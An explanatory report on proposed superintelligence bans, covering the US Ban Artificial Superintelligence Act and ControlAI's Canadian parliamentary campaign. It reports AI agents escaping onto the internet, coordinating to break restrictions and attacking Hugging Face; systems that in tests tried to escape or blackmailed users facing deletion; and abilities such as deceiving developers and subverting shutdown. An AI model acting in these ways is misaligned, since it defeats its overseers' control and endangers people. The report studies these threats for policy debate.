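Neither Johnson nor Cruz, the two men in the last row, rejects outright the idea that people could lose control of AI. Johnson wants models to be safe, and Cruz is frightened of some of them. President Trump did reject it, calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Republican members may be avoiding the question because they do not want to contradict him, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

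No one has published a count of members who think people may lose control of AI. Members have signed letters asking for cyber defence (35 signatories), a vote on safeguards (107) and quicker legislation (10), but several signed more than one, so the totals cannot be added. Members also differ on what to do about the danger. Hawley has put superintelligence into a bill without seeking a general ban, and Lieu has acknowledged the risk of extinction since 2023 but sponsors legislation for an off switch.

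Sanders's position has shifted the most. His warnings in late 2025 were mostly about workers, but when he announced the ban bill he said that companies were "losing control of the technology they are developing", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In the first week of December 2026 he told the Senate that AI should be a national emergency and that it was "insane" to keep building something that many experts say nobody can control. By then, Ansari had asked Democrats to make a pause and a ban their priority from the first day of the new Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

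Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a law should contain. The leading proposals were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, incident reporting and transparency rules, and some members still wanted a kill switch. Members had not agreed on whether federal law should override state laws. Before the election, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had discussed with Jeffries creating a select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, where members could hold the hearings Casar wanted.

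## What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act do, and who supports it?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States. It would also halt work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules for them. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and few other members of Congress have publicly supported it.

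### From announcement to bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Act on 3 September 2026 and published a one-page summary. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the legislation as "forthcoming". The sponsors unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, when it still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk mistakenly gave 3 September as the date of introduction.

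Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, between the two dates. Most of the members who called for new rules that month did so after his warning, but Sanders and Casar had already decided on a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The sponsors were reacting to the summer's incidents. Their announcement described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The messages it quoted included "We should obey collective". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, while members of the House later complained of a delay of about a week.

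The announcement also cited the companies' own promises. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate without better safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises and that the Act would hold them to their word. The Act would go well beyond the promises, which let each company decide whether its own safeguards are adequate. A federal department would make that decision for advanced systems, and building a superintelligence would be illegal regardless of the safeguards.

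### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier version is in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later one is in their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In both versions, a system counts as superintelligence if it passes either a test of skill or a test of power.

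| Part of the definition | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Skill compared with people | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
| Breadth of skill | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that fall just short | Covered if somebody could easily modify them to reach this level | Not mentioned |
| Power | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

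The removal of "match" matters most because AI that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superintelligence means something beyond it. The summary's definition would have covered both. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, Astra arguably met the summary's definition, and OpenAI would have had to stop deploying it and let federal officials supervise its destruction. Under the later wording, a system that only equals people is not a superintelligence, though the pause on advanced AI could still apply to its successors.

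The change in breadth also narrows the ban, because a model could match people at a broad range of tasks, such as programming, translation and mathematics, and still do worse than them at most others. The sponsors have not explained either edit, but they probably wanted to avoid banning a product already on sale, which would have made the bill much easier to attack.

Even the narrower definition, from the bill's sponsors, covers more than the 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), because a system need only exceed human performance in most domains, rather than beat all humans at nearly everything. The definition does not specify whose performance is the standard. If it is the average adult's, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already exceed it in many kinds of written work. If it is that of the best expert in each field, the ban is much narrower. The new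 department or a court would have to settle questions like this.

Without the phrase about easy modification, a developer could train a very capable system, disable or hide some of its skills, and claim that the version on sale falls short of superintelligence. Customers or thieves might then restore those skills. Regulators could still act against the system based on its power or the bill's rules on dangerous capabilities, but they would find it harder to prove that the permanent ban applied.

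The bill's test of power resembles the one in ControlAI's British draft. It depends on what a system could do, so a developer could not escape the ban by showing that the system obeys its owner. Casar gave the reason when he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem could therefore still support the ban because they fear the people who would control the system. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for the armed forces.

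No inspector could safely test whether a system can overthrow a government, so officials would have to judge it by lesser abilities they can measure.

### The banned precursors

For that reason the bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The September announcement added the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Casar also wanted to halt AI that develops new AI in place of human researchers, and told reporters it was critical for the bill to target this recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

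Most of these abilities are part of the usual argument about loss of control. A system that rewrites itself may change faster than its developers can test it, and one that deceives them may pass the tests anyway. Help with weapons is different because a narrow program that designs toxins could be extremely dangerous in a criminal's hands without being close to superintelligence, so "precursor" is a slightly misleading name for it. The sponsors may have included weapons because many more members of Congress worry about them. Ted Cruz's group of senators was negotiating a bill on that subject at the time.

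The sponsors' claims suggest that these rules would apply immediately. They said in a press release on 23 September that AI can already hack into computers, create viruses that have never existed and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, some existing systems have precursor characteristics, and this part of the bill would affect companies well before anyone built a superintelligence.

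Much would then depend on how strictly officials interpreted each item. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and a model that plays poker has to bluff. A workable rule on deception would have to be narrower, covering, for example, systems that mislead their developers about their own behaviour. "Uplift" towards a weapon is also a matter of degree, because even a textbook provides some. Officials would need to compare what people can do with and without the model, and decide how large a difference is too large.

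Under the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but for a precursor it would supervise only the removal of dangerous capabilities. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), officials could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Removing a capability is difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the skill remains in the model and people sometimes find ways around the refusal.

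### The pause and who would lift it

The pause on advanced AI would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is administrative, unlike those in FLI's statement, so everybody could tell when the department had met it.

Setting up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and writing its rules could still take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it began work the following March, but it took over existing agencies with staff and offices. The new department would have to recruit people who understand the most advanced models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Federal agencies also normally publish draft rules and consider comments before adopting final ones, which often takes a year or more. Unless Congress allowed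 a faster process, the pause would probably last more than a year.

The president would nominate the department's secretary, and so would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. A president who sided with the industry could end it early by approving weak rules. One who refused to set up the department would prolong it.

The summary does not specify how advanced a system must be before the pause applies, and Tom's Guide mentions only "certain technical requirements". Regulators often use the computing power spent on training, because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. PauseAI's 2024 treaty proposal, for example, set one of its limits at 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3. If the Act used a threshold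 of 10^25, the pause would stop companies from training new models of either size. A threshold ten times higher would allow a new model of GPT-4's size but still block one of Grok-3's size.

A fixed threshold would also become less effective over time. As methods improve, companies can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so systems that would once have exceeded the threshold would fall below it. The rules on precursors would partly cover this gap, since they depend on what a system can do. A model that helped somebody design a pathogen would be illegal however little computing power its developer had used.

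Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide expects that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but that more powerful versions might arrive later.

### Approval and punishment

Roll Call reported that once the department lifted the pause, companies would have to submit plans to it before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions, and officials would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence.

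The early checks matter because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require approval before release, which would not cover that stage. Under the Act, officials could refuse a plan before training began or demand better isolation for the tests, though they would be judging a system that did not exist yet.

Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He is right on the point that matters to his bill, because a food truck usually needs a permit before it opens and no federal agency issues permits for training AI models. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since companies that sell AI must obey general laws on fraud, product safety and computer crime.

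Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors compared this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reported that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting outside companies, who recklessly break the law. Junior engineers who followed instructions would apparently not face prison. The ban would cover developing, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, so a firm that bought one would also be liable.

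Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. That standard suits a technology whose makers cannot always predict the results, because a company would have a defence if a new skill surprised it, but not if it had ignored its own test results. It also gives executives a reason to avoid testing, since there would be less evidence against them if they never ordered a test. The department would therefore have to make testing compulsory for the standard to work.

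Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk defines this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide says a company would lose its authorisation to operate and the government would seize intellectual property and assets connected with the offence. Seizure alone could put a company out of business if it depends on a few very valuable models. ControlAI's British draft is harsher on individuals but milder on companies.

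### Endorsers and doubters

Several current employees of AI companies, along with outside experts, supported the bill in a statement that its sponsors shared with the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times quoted two of the employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He said he was not speaking for his employer.

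These endorsements show that some of the people building the technology want the government to stop them, and both men supported penalties that could close the companies they work for. But neither gave much of an argument for a permanent ban. Scholz wanted one "for the foreseeable future", and somebody who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right has a reason to reconsider once the odds improve. Their remarks fit FLI's conditional prohibition better than the text they endorsed. A permanent law can still be repealed, though, so the mismatch may not have troubled them.

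Sanders and Casar were the only members of Congress named in the press release that introduced the bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was also calling for a ban by November. By comparison, 107 House Democrats signed Sam Liccardo's letter asking for votes on milder safeguards. Ro Khanna, who often sides with progressives and supports kill switches, issued his own statement on the day the bill was introduced, asking for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

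The bill's breadth probably discouraged some members, because cosponsors have to accept all of it. A member who accepts a ban on superintelligence may object to a new cabinet department, and one who likes federal licensing may dislike 20-year sentences or a pause with no end date. A bill with only the ban might attract more cosponsors, including some Republicans, but it would do nothing about the systems that attacked Hugging Face.

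The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that had endorsed the kill-switch bill, did not endorse this one. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not say what that approach would be. Three weeks earlier he had written in the Washington Examiner that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China should reach an enforceable and verifiable deal to end the AI race, so he seems to object to the United States acting first rather than to limits on AI.

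The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, opposed the bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026), arguing that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. His criticism applies much better to the pause than to the ban, because AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to help produce useful new medicines. Narrow scientific tools might stay below the pause's threshold, but a general model that was better at biology than today's could well exceed it, and under the bill patients would wait longer for whatever it discovered.

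### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. They fear that American companies would stop while Chinese ones carried on. President Trump, who opposes limits of this kind, said the day before the bill appeared that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China.

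According to Roll Call, Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address the point about China. The bill addresses that point more directly, since it would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, to coordinate with allies and to use export controls to prevent anyone from building it abroad. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi, who was visiting Washington that week.

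The law could require officials to negotiate, but China could still refuse to agree, and the American restrictions would apply even without a treaty. Critics can reasonably object that stopping first would leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation. A supporter would answer that the United States can hardly ask China to give up superintelligence while American companies race towards it. A possible compromise is a pause that starts only when China accepts the same limits, much as Stop the AI Race asked each company to pause if the others did.

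The objection is weaker against the ban than against the pause. If Alex Sobel and FLI's Anthony Aguirre are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, winning the race would bring no advantage. But someone who thinks China might build a superintelligence it could control has good reason to fear a ban that binds only Americans.

The pause would apply to systems that companies can mostly control and that governments want for defence, science and business, so a country that paused alone really would give something up. By the reasoning that ControlAI's Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour applied to data centres, the Act's ban is sound but its pause is premature.

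Whether a pause would let China catch up depends on how long it lasted and how large the American lead is. If Trump is right that the lead is large, the United States could stop for some months and stay ahead. Export controls on advanced chips would slow Chinese developers in the meantime, though the controls have not stopped them from building capable models. But a pause that ended only when a new department had finished its rules could last long enough to erase the lead, and the sponsors have not said what they would do if China caught up first.

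### After the midterms

Tom's Guide reported that the bill was still in committee. In September, Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority if Democrats retook the House and Senate in the November elections, Common Dreams reported.

Democrats won control of Congress, so from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. Ansari wants them to start with a pause and a ban, but most of her colleagues prefer milder rules. The select committee on AI that Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had discussed could at least give the bill a hearing.

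The bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce the Act under new numbers, and any cosponsors would have to add their names again. The two sponsors could also change the text, for example by separating the ban from the pause or by stating whose performance a superintelligence must exceed.

Passing the Act would still be very difficult. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support even with a Senate majority. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence. Unless he changes his mind, the Act is very unlikely to become law before his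 term ends in January 2029.

The Act could still influence the next presidential election. The Associated Press described it as an indication of how progressives would approach AI before the 2028 campaign. Potential candidates have been publishing their own plans, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled theirs. A House vote on the Act would make every representative take a recorded position on a ban, even if the Senate never considered it.

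## How did Canadian MPs and senators come to support a prohibition?

On 3 June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign statement with 33 supporters from both houses of Parliament. They asked Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, whereas ControlAI's British supporters had asked only for regulation. One former AI researcher had helped build support beforehand through months of private briefings, and people from ControlAI had testified to several parliamentary committees. About two-thirds of the supporters joined through one MP's endorsement on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, a party that seeks independence for Quebec.

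### Samuel Buteau's briefings

Samuel Buteau leads ControlAI's work in Canada. He has spent more than ten years in AI research and came to the group from Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, where he worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Buteau briefed 34 of them in February 2026, more than twice the monthly average, and ControlAI claims no other non-profit reached as many that month.

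These figures should be easier to check than ControlAI's American ones. Registered lobbyists in Canada have to file monthly reports naming the MPs and senators they met by appointment, while American lobbyists report only the chamber. The Canadian total also leaves out aides. ControlAI says it had briefed 18 members of Congress in person, so its Canadian campaign, with one employee in the country, reached more than six times as many legislators.

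Buteau talks to politicians about extinction and little else, according to abramdemski, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong and speaks to him regularly. Buteau once made some effort to persuade a politician not to confuse extinction with other worries about AI. This account comes from an admirer, but it fits ControlAI's rule against spending time on other AI issues.

He was doing this when the subject was getting little attention. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that warnings of an existential threat had largely faded from the headlines once Donald Trump took office and countries such as Canada turned to the economic benefits of AI. The 33 Canadians signed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Most members of the US Congress who called for new rules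 did so afterwards.

### Testimony to the Commons ethics committee

In autumn 2025, the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics was studying the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified on 1 December. The transcript, the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), lists both as executives of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Leahy told the members that he also advised ControlAI, and Alfour said he had helped to found ControlAI.

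Leahy began with 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He wanted to show that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. The ozone comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals with others that did the same job, but nothing harmless would do everything that developers hope for from a superintelligence.

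He recommended that Canada should:

- publicly recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security that could cause human extinction;
- begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it and to restrict precursors such as recursive self-improvement;
- prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Alfour said that a country can safely ban superintelligence unilaterally, but should restrict useful precursors, such as data centres and hacking skills, only by international agreement. He and Leahy draw the same distinction in the American dispute over data centres.

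Seven members asked questions. Their doubts were practical, and none challenged the claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped on its own, and the chair cut Alfour's answer short. Michael Barrett, another Conservative, then asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour replied that whoever builds a superintelligence loses along with everybody else, but he conceded that below that level there is "an actual race", in which countries do benefit from stronger systems. This answered Barrett's question about the ban itself, but limits on precursors would still depend on a treaty that included Canada's rivals.

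Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, accepted what the witnesses said about the danger but was not optimistic about an international agreement. He asked whether they wanted to halt the development of these systems or their use, since companies build most of them outside Canada. Leahy wanted to regulate development. He said uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build, whereas a superintelligence would probably be a computer file that nobody could ever delete. He added that he enjoyed today's AI and did not want to halt all of it.

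Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois concluded from the testimony that AI was "a monster in the making". He asked about an "off-switch" that Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed to the committee a week earlier. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript of that meeting, Bourgon, who grew up in Ontario, had focused his testimony on the dangers of AI smarter than the smartest humans. By Thériault's account, Bourgon thought a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible, so governments should first build the legal and technical means to carry one out. Leahy thought this would be useful, mostly politically. Someone at a large technology company had told him that nobody there knew where all its servers were. But he would not rely on a switch, because people might not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too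 late to use it.

Other members asked whether Canada's existing policy was enough. Linda Lapointe and Leslie Church, both Liberals, asked about the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems. Alfour said that the institute observes but cannot constrain anybody, and that somebody should have that power. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, pointed out that the national AI strategy then in force listed commercialisation first and standards second. He also quoted the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on moving away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Leahy and Alfour wanted protection to come first.

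In the committee's second hour, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who specialises in AI risk, recommended a different approach. She said that leading researchers disagree about where the technology is heading, and she favoured guidance and standards suited to each use, as in Britain and Singapore. Sari asked whether superintelligence would still continue to develop under such rules. Piovesan agreed that her approach "doesn't necessarily stop the development of AGI". Her rules deal with what a law firm or a hospital does with a product, while the campaigners' rules would apply to a system before there was a product to sell.

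Andrea Miotti of ControlAI appeared before the same committee on 26 January 2026, alongside Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Another witness that day urged Canada to lead global talks towards an AI treaty (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026), so ControlAI was not alone in proposing a Canadian diplomatic effort. Thériault had complained in December that Solomon did not want to meet the committee, but Solomon appeared on 5 February. A week later, another Bloc MP, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, told the science committee that no mechanism existed to regulate superintelligence (openparliament.ca). Thériault and Blanchette-Joncas had thus taken up the subject on separate committees months before the Bloc endorsed the campaign.

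### Testimony to the Senate

Buteau made his own case to the Senate's human rights committee on 23 February, the day it began studying AI, after meeting four MPs earlier that day. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he told senators that the most important human right is the right to life and that AI companies were gambling with everybody's. He mainly argued that a ban is enforceable, because the most advanced AI needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, in buildings visible from space. A few key countries could therefore monitor one another and make sure nobody built a superintelligence in secret.

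He added that countries should prevent the technology "until it would be safe to do so". This conditional prohibition is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's open letter and softer than the unconditional ban Miotti asks for.

Buteau also told the senators that ControlAI had more than 100 public supporters "within the U.K. Parliament", and in April Leahy told another committee that over 100 members of the British Parliament were calling for binding regulation. Both exaggerated, since only 88 of the people on ControlAI's published British list sit at Westminster.

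David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, and MIRI's Bourgon were on the same panel as Buteau. Three days later, on 26 February, Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the Senate's social affairs committee, which was running a separate study of AI. Krueger and Hinton both later endorsed the campaign statement.

Leahy appeared before the Senate's transport and communications committee on the evening of 15 April, this time as ControlAI's US director, and the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) shows a more sceptical audience. Donna Dasko asked what a machine seeking control would want, since it has no human desire for wealth or prestige. Leahy said that nobody knows, and that systems in tests had tried to escape or had blackmailed their users when threatened with deletion, without being programmed to. He expected danger from millions of AI systems competing for power and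 resources rather than from one machine with a plan. When Dasko asked how they would take control of a democracy, he described a personal "KGB agent" for every citizen, able to bribe, threaten and deceive, which software could provide far more cheaply than any intelligence service.

Duncan Wilson doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. He compared it to squeezing Jell-O, because companies would move to countries willing to take the risk. Leahy said that countries should sanction those that refused to comply and should "reserve the right to self-defence", as they would against weapons of mass destruction. That answer is coherent, but it describes what the United States might do, since Canada has little power to force anyone to stop.

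Todd Lewis asked whether AI could police other AI. Leahy thought nobody was doing adequate work on this for AI smarter than people, and compared the situation with nuclear power, where an engineer must convince the regulator that a reactor is safe before anyone builds it. Nobody could make such a case for a superintelligence today, so the same rule would prevent anyone from building one.

Some of what he told the senators was overconfident. He said it was rare to find an expert who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away. Piovesan had told MPs that technologists she had heard from said it was "decades away or less", a much wider range.

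The chair, Larry Smith, joked that he needed a blood pressure pill. Dawn Arnold, who had also attended Buteau's hearing in February, found the testimony "somewhat panic-inducing" and asked whether anyone in the world was acting on it. Paula Simons was unimpressed. She said she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, so she would question the other witness, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary.

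Laidlaw took Leahy's warning seriously and admitted that he was terrifying her too. She agreed that some uses of AI should be "no-go zones" rather than risks to manage. But she did not expect governments in general to coordinate as he hoped, and suggested working with like-minded countries on laws that fit together. That plan is realistic for deepfakes and chatbots, which a country can regulate where people use them, but a single powerful country that refused to cooperate could undermine a ban on superintelligence.

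### What came of the hearings

Several committees were still at work when the campaign began. The human rights committee was hearing witnesses on AI in May. The Commons industry committee held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and was expected to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026). The Senate's social affairs committee has published an interim report and has until 31 December 2026 to submit its final one.

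ControlAI lists four committees that heard its witnesses and three that accepted its written submissions as evidence, namely the Senate human rights committee and the Commons ethics and industry committees. It does not claim that any of them adopted a recommendation. Committees routinely accept submissions, and doing so does not imply agreement. ControlAI publishes details such as how many lawmakers it briefed in February, so it would surely mention a committee that had endorsed its ban.

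The hearings don't seem to have won many supporters directly either. None of the ten senators who attended Leahy's session in April had joined the campaign by mid-June. Of the eight MPs who took part in the December hearing, including the chair, only Thériault counted as a supporter, through his party. Two of the seven senators at Buteau's hearing, Mary Jane McCallum and Paulette Senior, later became supporters. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that private meetings mattered more than testimony.

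### What the statement asks for

The supporters signed a text of three short paragraphs. They define superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. As in ControlAI's other texts, uncontrollability is part of the definition. They then cite warnings from Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads that AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This is slightly stronger than the 2023 statement on AI risk, whose signatories wanted the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war but did not claim that the two dangers were equally great.

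The supporters end by demanding that Canada seek an international "trust but verify" regime that would outlaw superintelligence. The phrase is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in his dealings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. He quoted it in 1987 when the two men signed the nuclear treaty that Leahy had described to MPs, which allowed each side to inspect the other's missile sites.

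Applied to AI, it would work roughly like this. Each country would promise that nobody within its borders would build a superintelligence, and would enforce the promise with its own laws. Other countries would check compliance by watching its large data centres, counting its advanced chips and perhaps sending inspectors. Leahy told senators that a country caught cheating should face sanctions or worse.

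Inspectors cannot count superintelligences the way they count missiles, because what matters is what a system can do. The best candidate for them to monitor instead is the huge amount of computing power that Buteau described, though he said only that advanced AI needs it "right now". Alfour had told MPs that superintelligence becomes easier to build over time and that the list of precursors therefore keeps growing. If he is right, inspectors who begin with a few giant sites would later have to cover many smaller ones doing ordinary business, and governments would find the agreement harder to accept every year.

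Canada would also need the United States and China to join a superintelligence treaty, because most of the companies capable of building superintelligence are there. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which saved lives even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, because each mine that a country destroyed could no longer hurt anybody. Verification has some official backing. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a statement in which 20 countries proposed to explore an institution that could "enable verification". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the countries wanted the institution to set standards and did not mention a ban.

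ControlAI's requests became less demanding for Canada itself over six months.

| Request | Leahy to MPs, December 2025 | Leahy to senators, April 2026 | Campaign statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat superintelligence as a security threat | Yes, and recognise the extinction risk | Yes, and recognise the extinction risk | Yes, as a national security priority |
| Negotiate an international prohibition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
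| Restrict precursors | Yes, in the agreement | Not among his recommendations | Not mentioned |
| Ban development in Canada | Yes | Replaced by monitoring and scenario planning | Not explicitly, though Canada should protect people from it "at home and abroad" |

When asked, Leahy still told the senators that trying to build superintelligence should be illegal. But a lawmaker can support the June statement without supporting any new Canadian law, which makes it easier to support than ControlAI's draft bill for Britain, which includes life sentences. An MP might reasonably say that no Canadian company is close to superintelligence, so a domestic ban would change little. By Alfour's reasoning, Canada would give up little by passing a ban for the same reason, and would negotiate more credibly if it had already passed one.

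The text also has no test for deciding when a system is superintelligent, no deadline for starting talks and no plan for countries that refuse to join. It does not specify whether the prohibition would ever end, so supporters can sign it whether they agree with Buteau that people should wait until the technology is safe or with Miotti that it never will be.

### Who supports it

ControlAI listed 13 names at launch. Twelve people signed as individuals, and Martin Champoux signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". The table uses the parties and Senate groups that ControlAI gives, since most Canadian senators belong to no party and sit in loose groups. The later names come from AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, a third-party record.

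| Chamber | Party or group | Supporters on 3 June | Added by 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux, for the party's MPs | |
| | Conservative | Joël Godin, William Stevenson, Arnold Viersen, Cathay Wagantall | |
| | Liberal | Steven Guilbeault, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson | |
| | Independent | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay | |
| Senate | Independent Senators Group | Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate | |
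| | Canadian Senators Group | Colin Deacon | |
| | Conservative | Mary Jane McCallum | |
| | Not given | | Jim Quinn, Paulette Senior, Judy White |

The figure of 33 comes from abramdemski's announcement, and another entry in the tracker has "more than 30". Subtracting the 12 individuals leaves 21 for the Bloc. The party won 22 seats in the 2025 election, but ControlAI lists one of those MPs, Savard-Tremblay, as an independent, so it most likely counted all 21 remaining Bloc MPs. On the same basis, the three senators who joined by 19 June brought the total to 36.

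ControlAI published only Champoux's name and did not explain how the party reached its decision, so it is unclear whether all 21 agreed individually. The Bloc's MPs may have voted, or their leader may have decided for them. Thériault and Blanchette-Joncas had shown interest in committee, but some of their colleagues may never have met Buteau. Unlike a signature, a party endorsement commits the Bloc to a position that its spokespeople can defend in Parliament, but it is weaker evidence of how many MPs personally support a prohibition. Thirteen sitting lawmakers had lent their own names at launch, and 16 had done so by 19 June.

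The individual supporters have very different political backgrounds. Guilbeault is a former Greenpeace campaigner, and Wagantall has sponsored a bill to ban abortions based on the sex of the fetus. All three Liberals have been cabinet ministers. The list has no New Democrats or Greens, which is surprising because the American left has taken up the cause. About three-quarters of the 33 supporters represent Quebec. They are the Bloc's MPs, plus Godin, Guilbeault, Savard-Tremblay and Loffreda.

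### Reactions and criticism

Canadian journalists seem to have paid little attention to the launch, which came one day before the government published its national AI strategy, "AI for All". The strategy probably interested the same reporters more. Its aims, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, include building up Canadian AI companies and speeding up "safe and responsible adoption". abramdemski, who said he used to be ambivalent about government intervention in AI safety, asked other LessWrong readers to publicise the campaign. He thought its reception would strongly influence whether more politicians signed.

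The hearings had received some coverage. Five days after Leahy appeared in the Senate, The Wire Report, a trade publication for the telecommunications and media industries, published *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). The headline did not mention extinction, the subject Buteau insists on, although the article mentioned it in its first paragraph.

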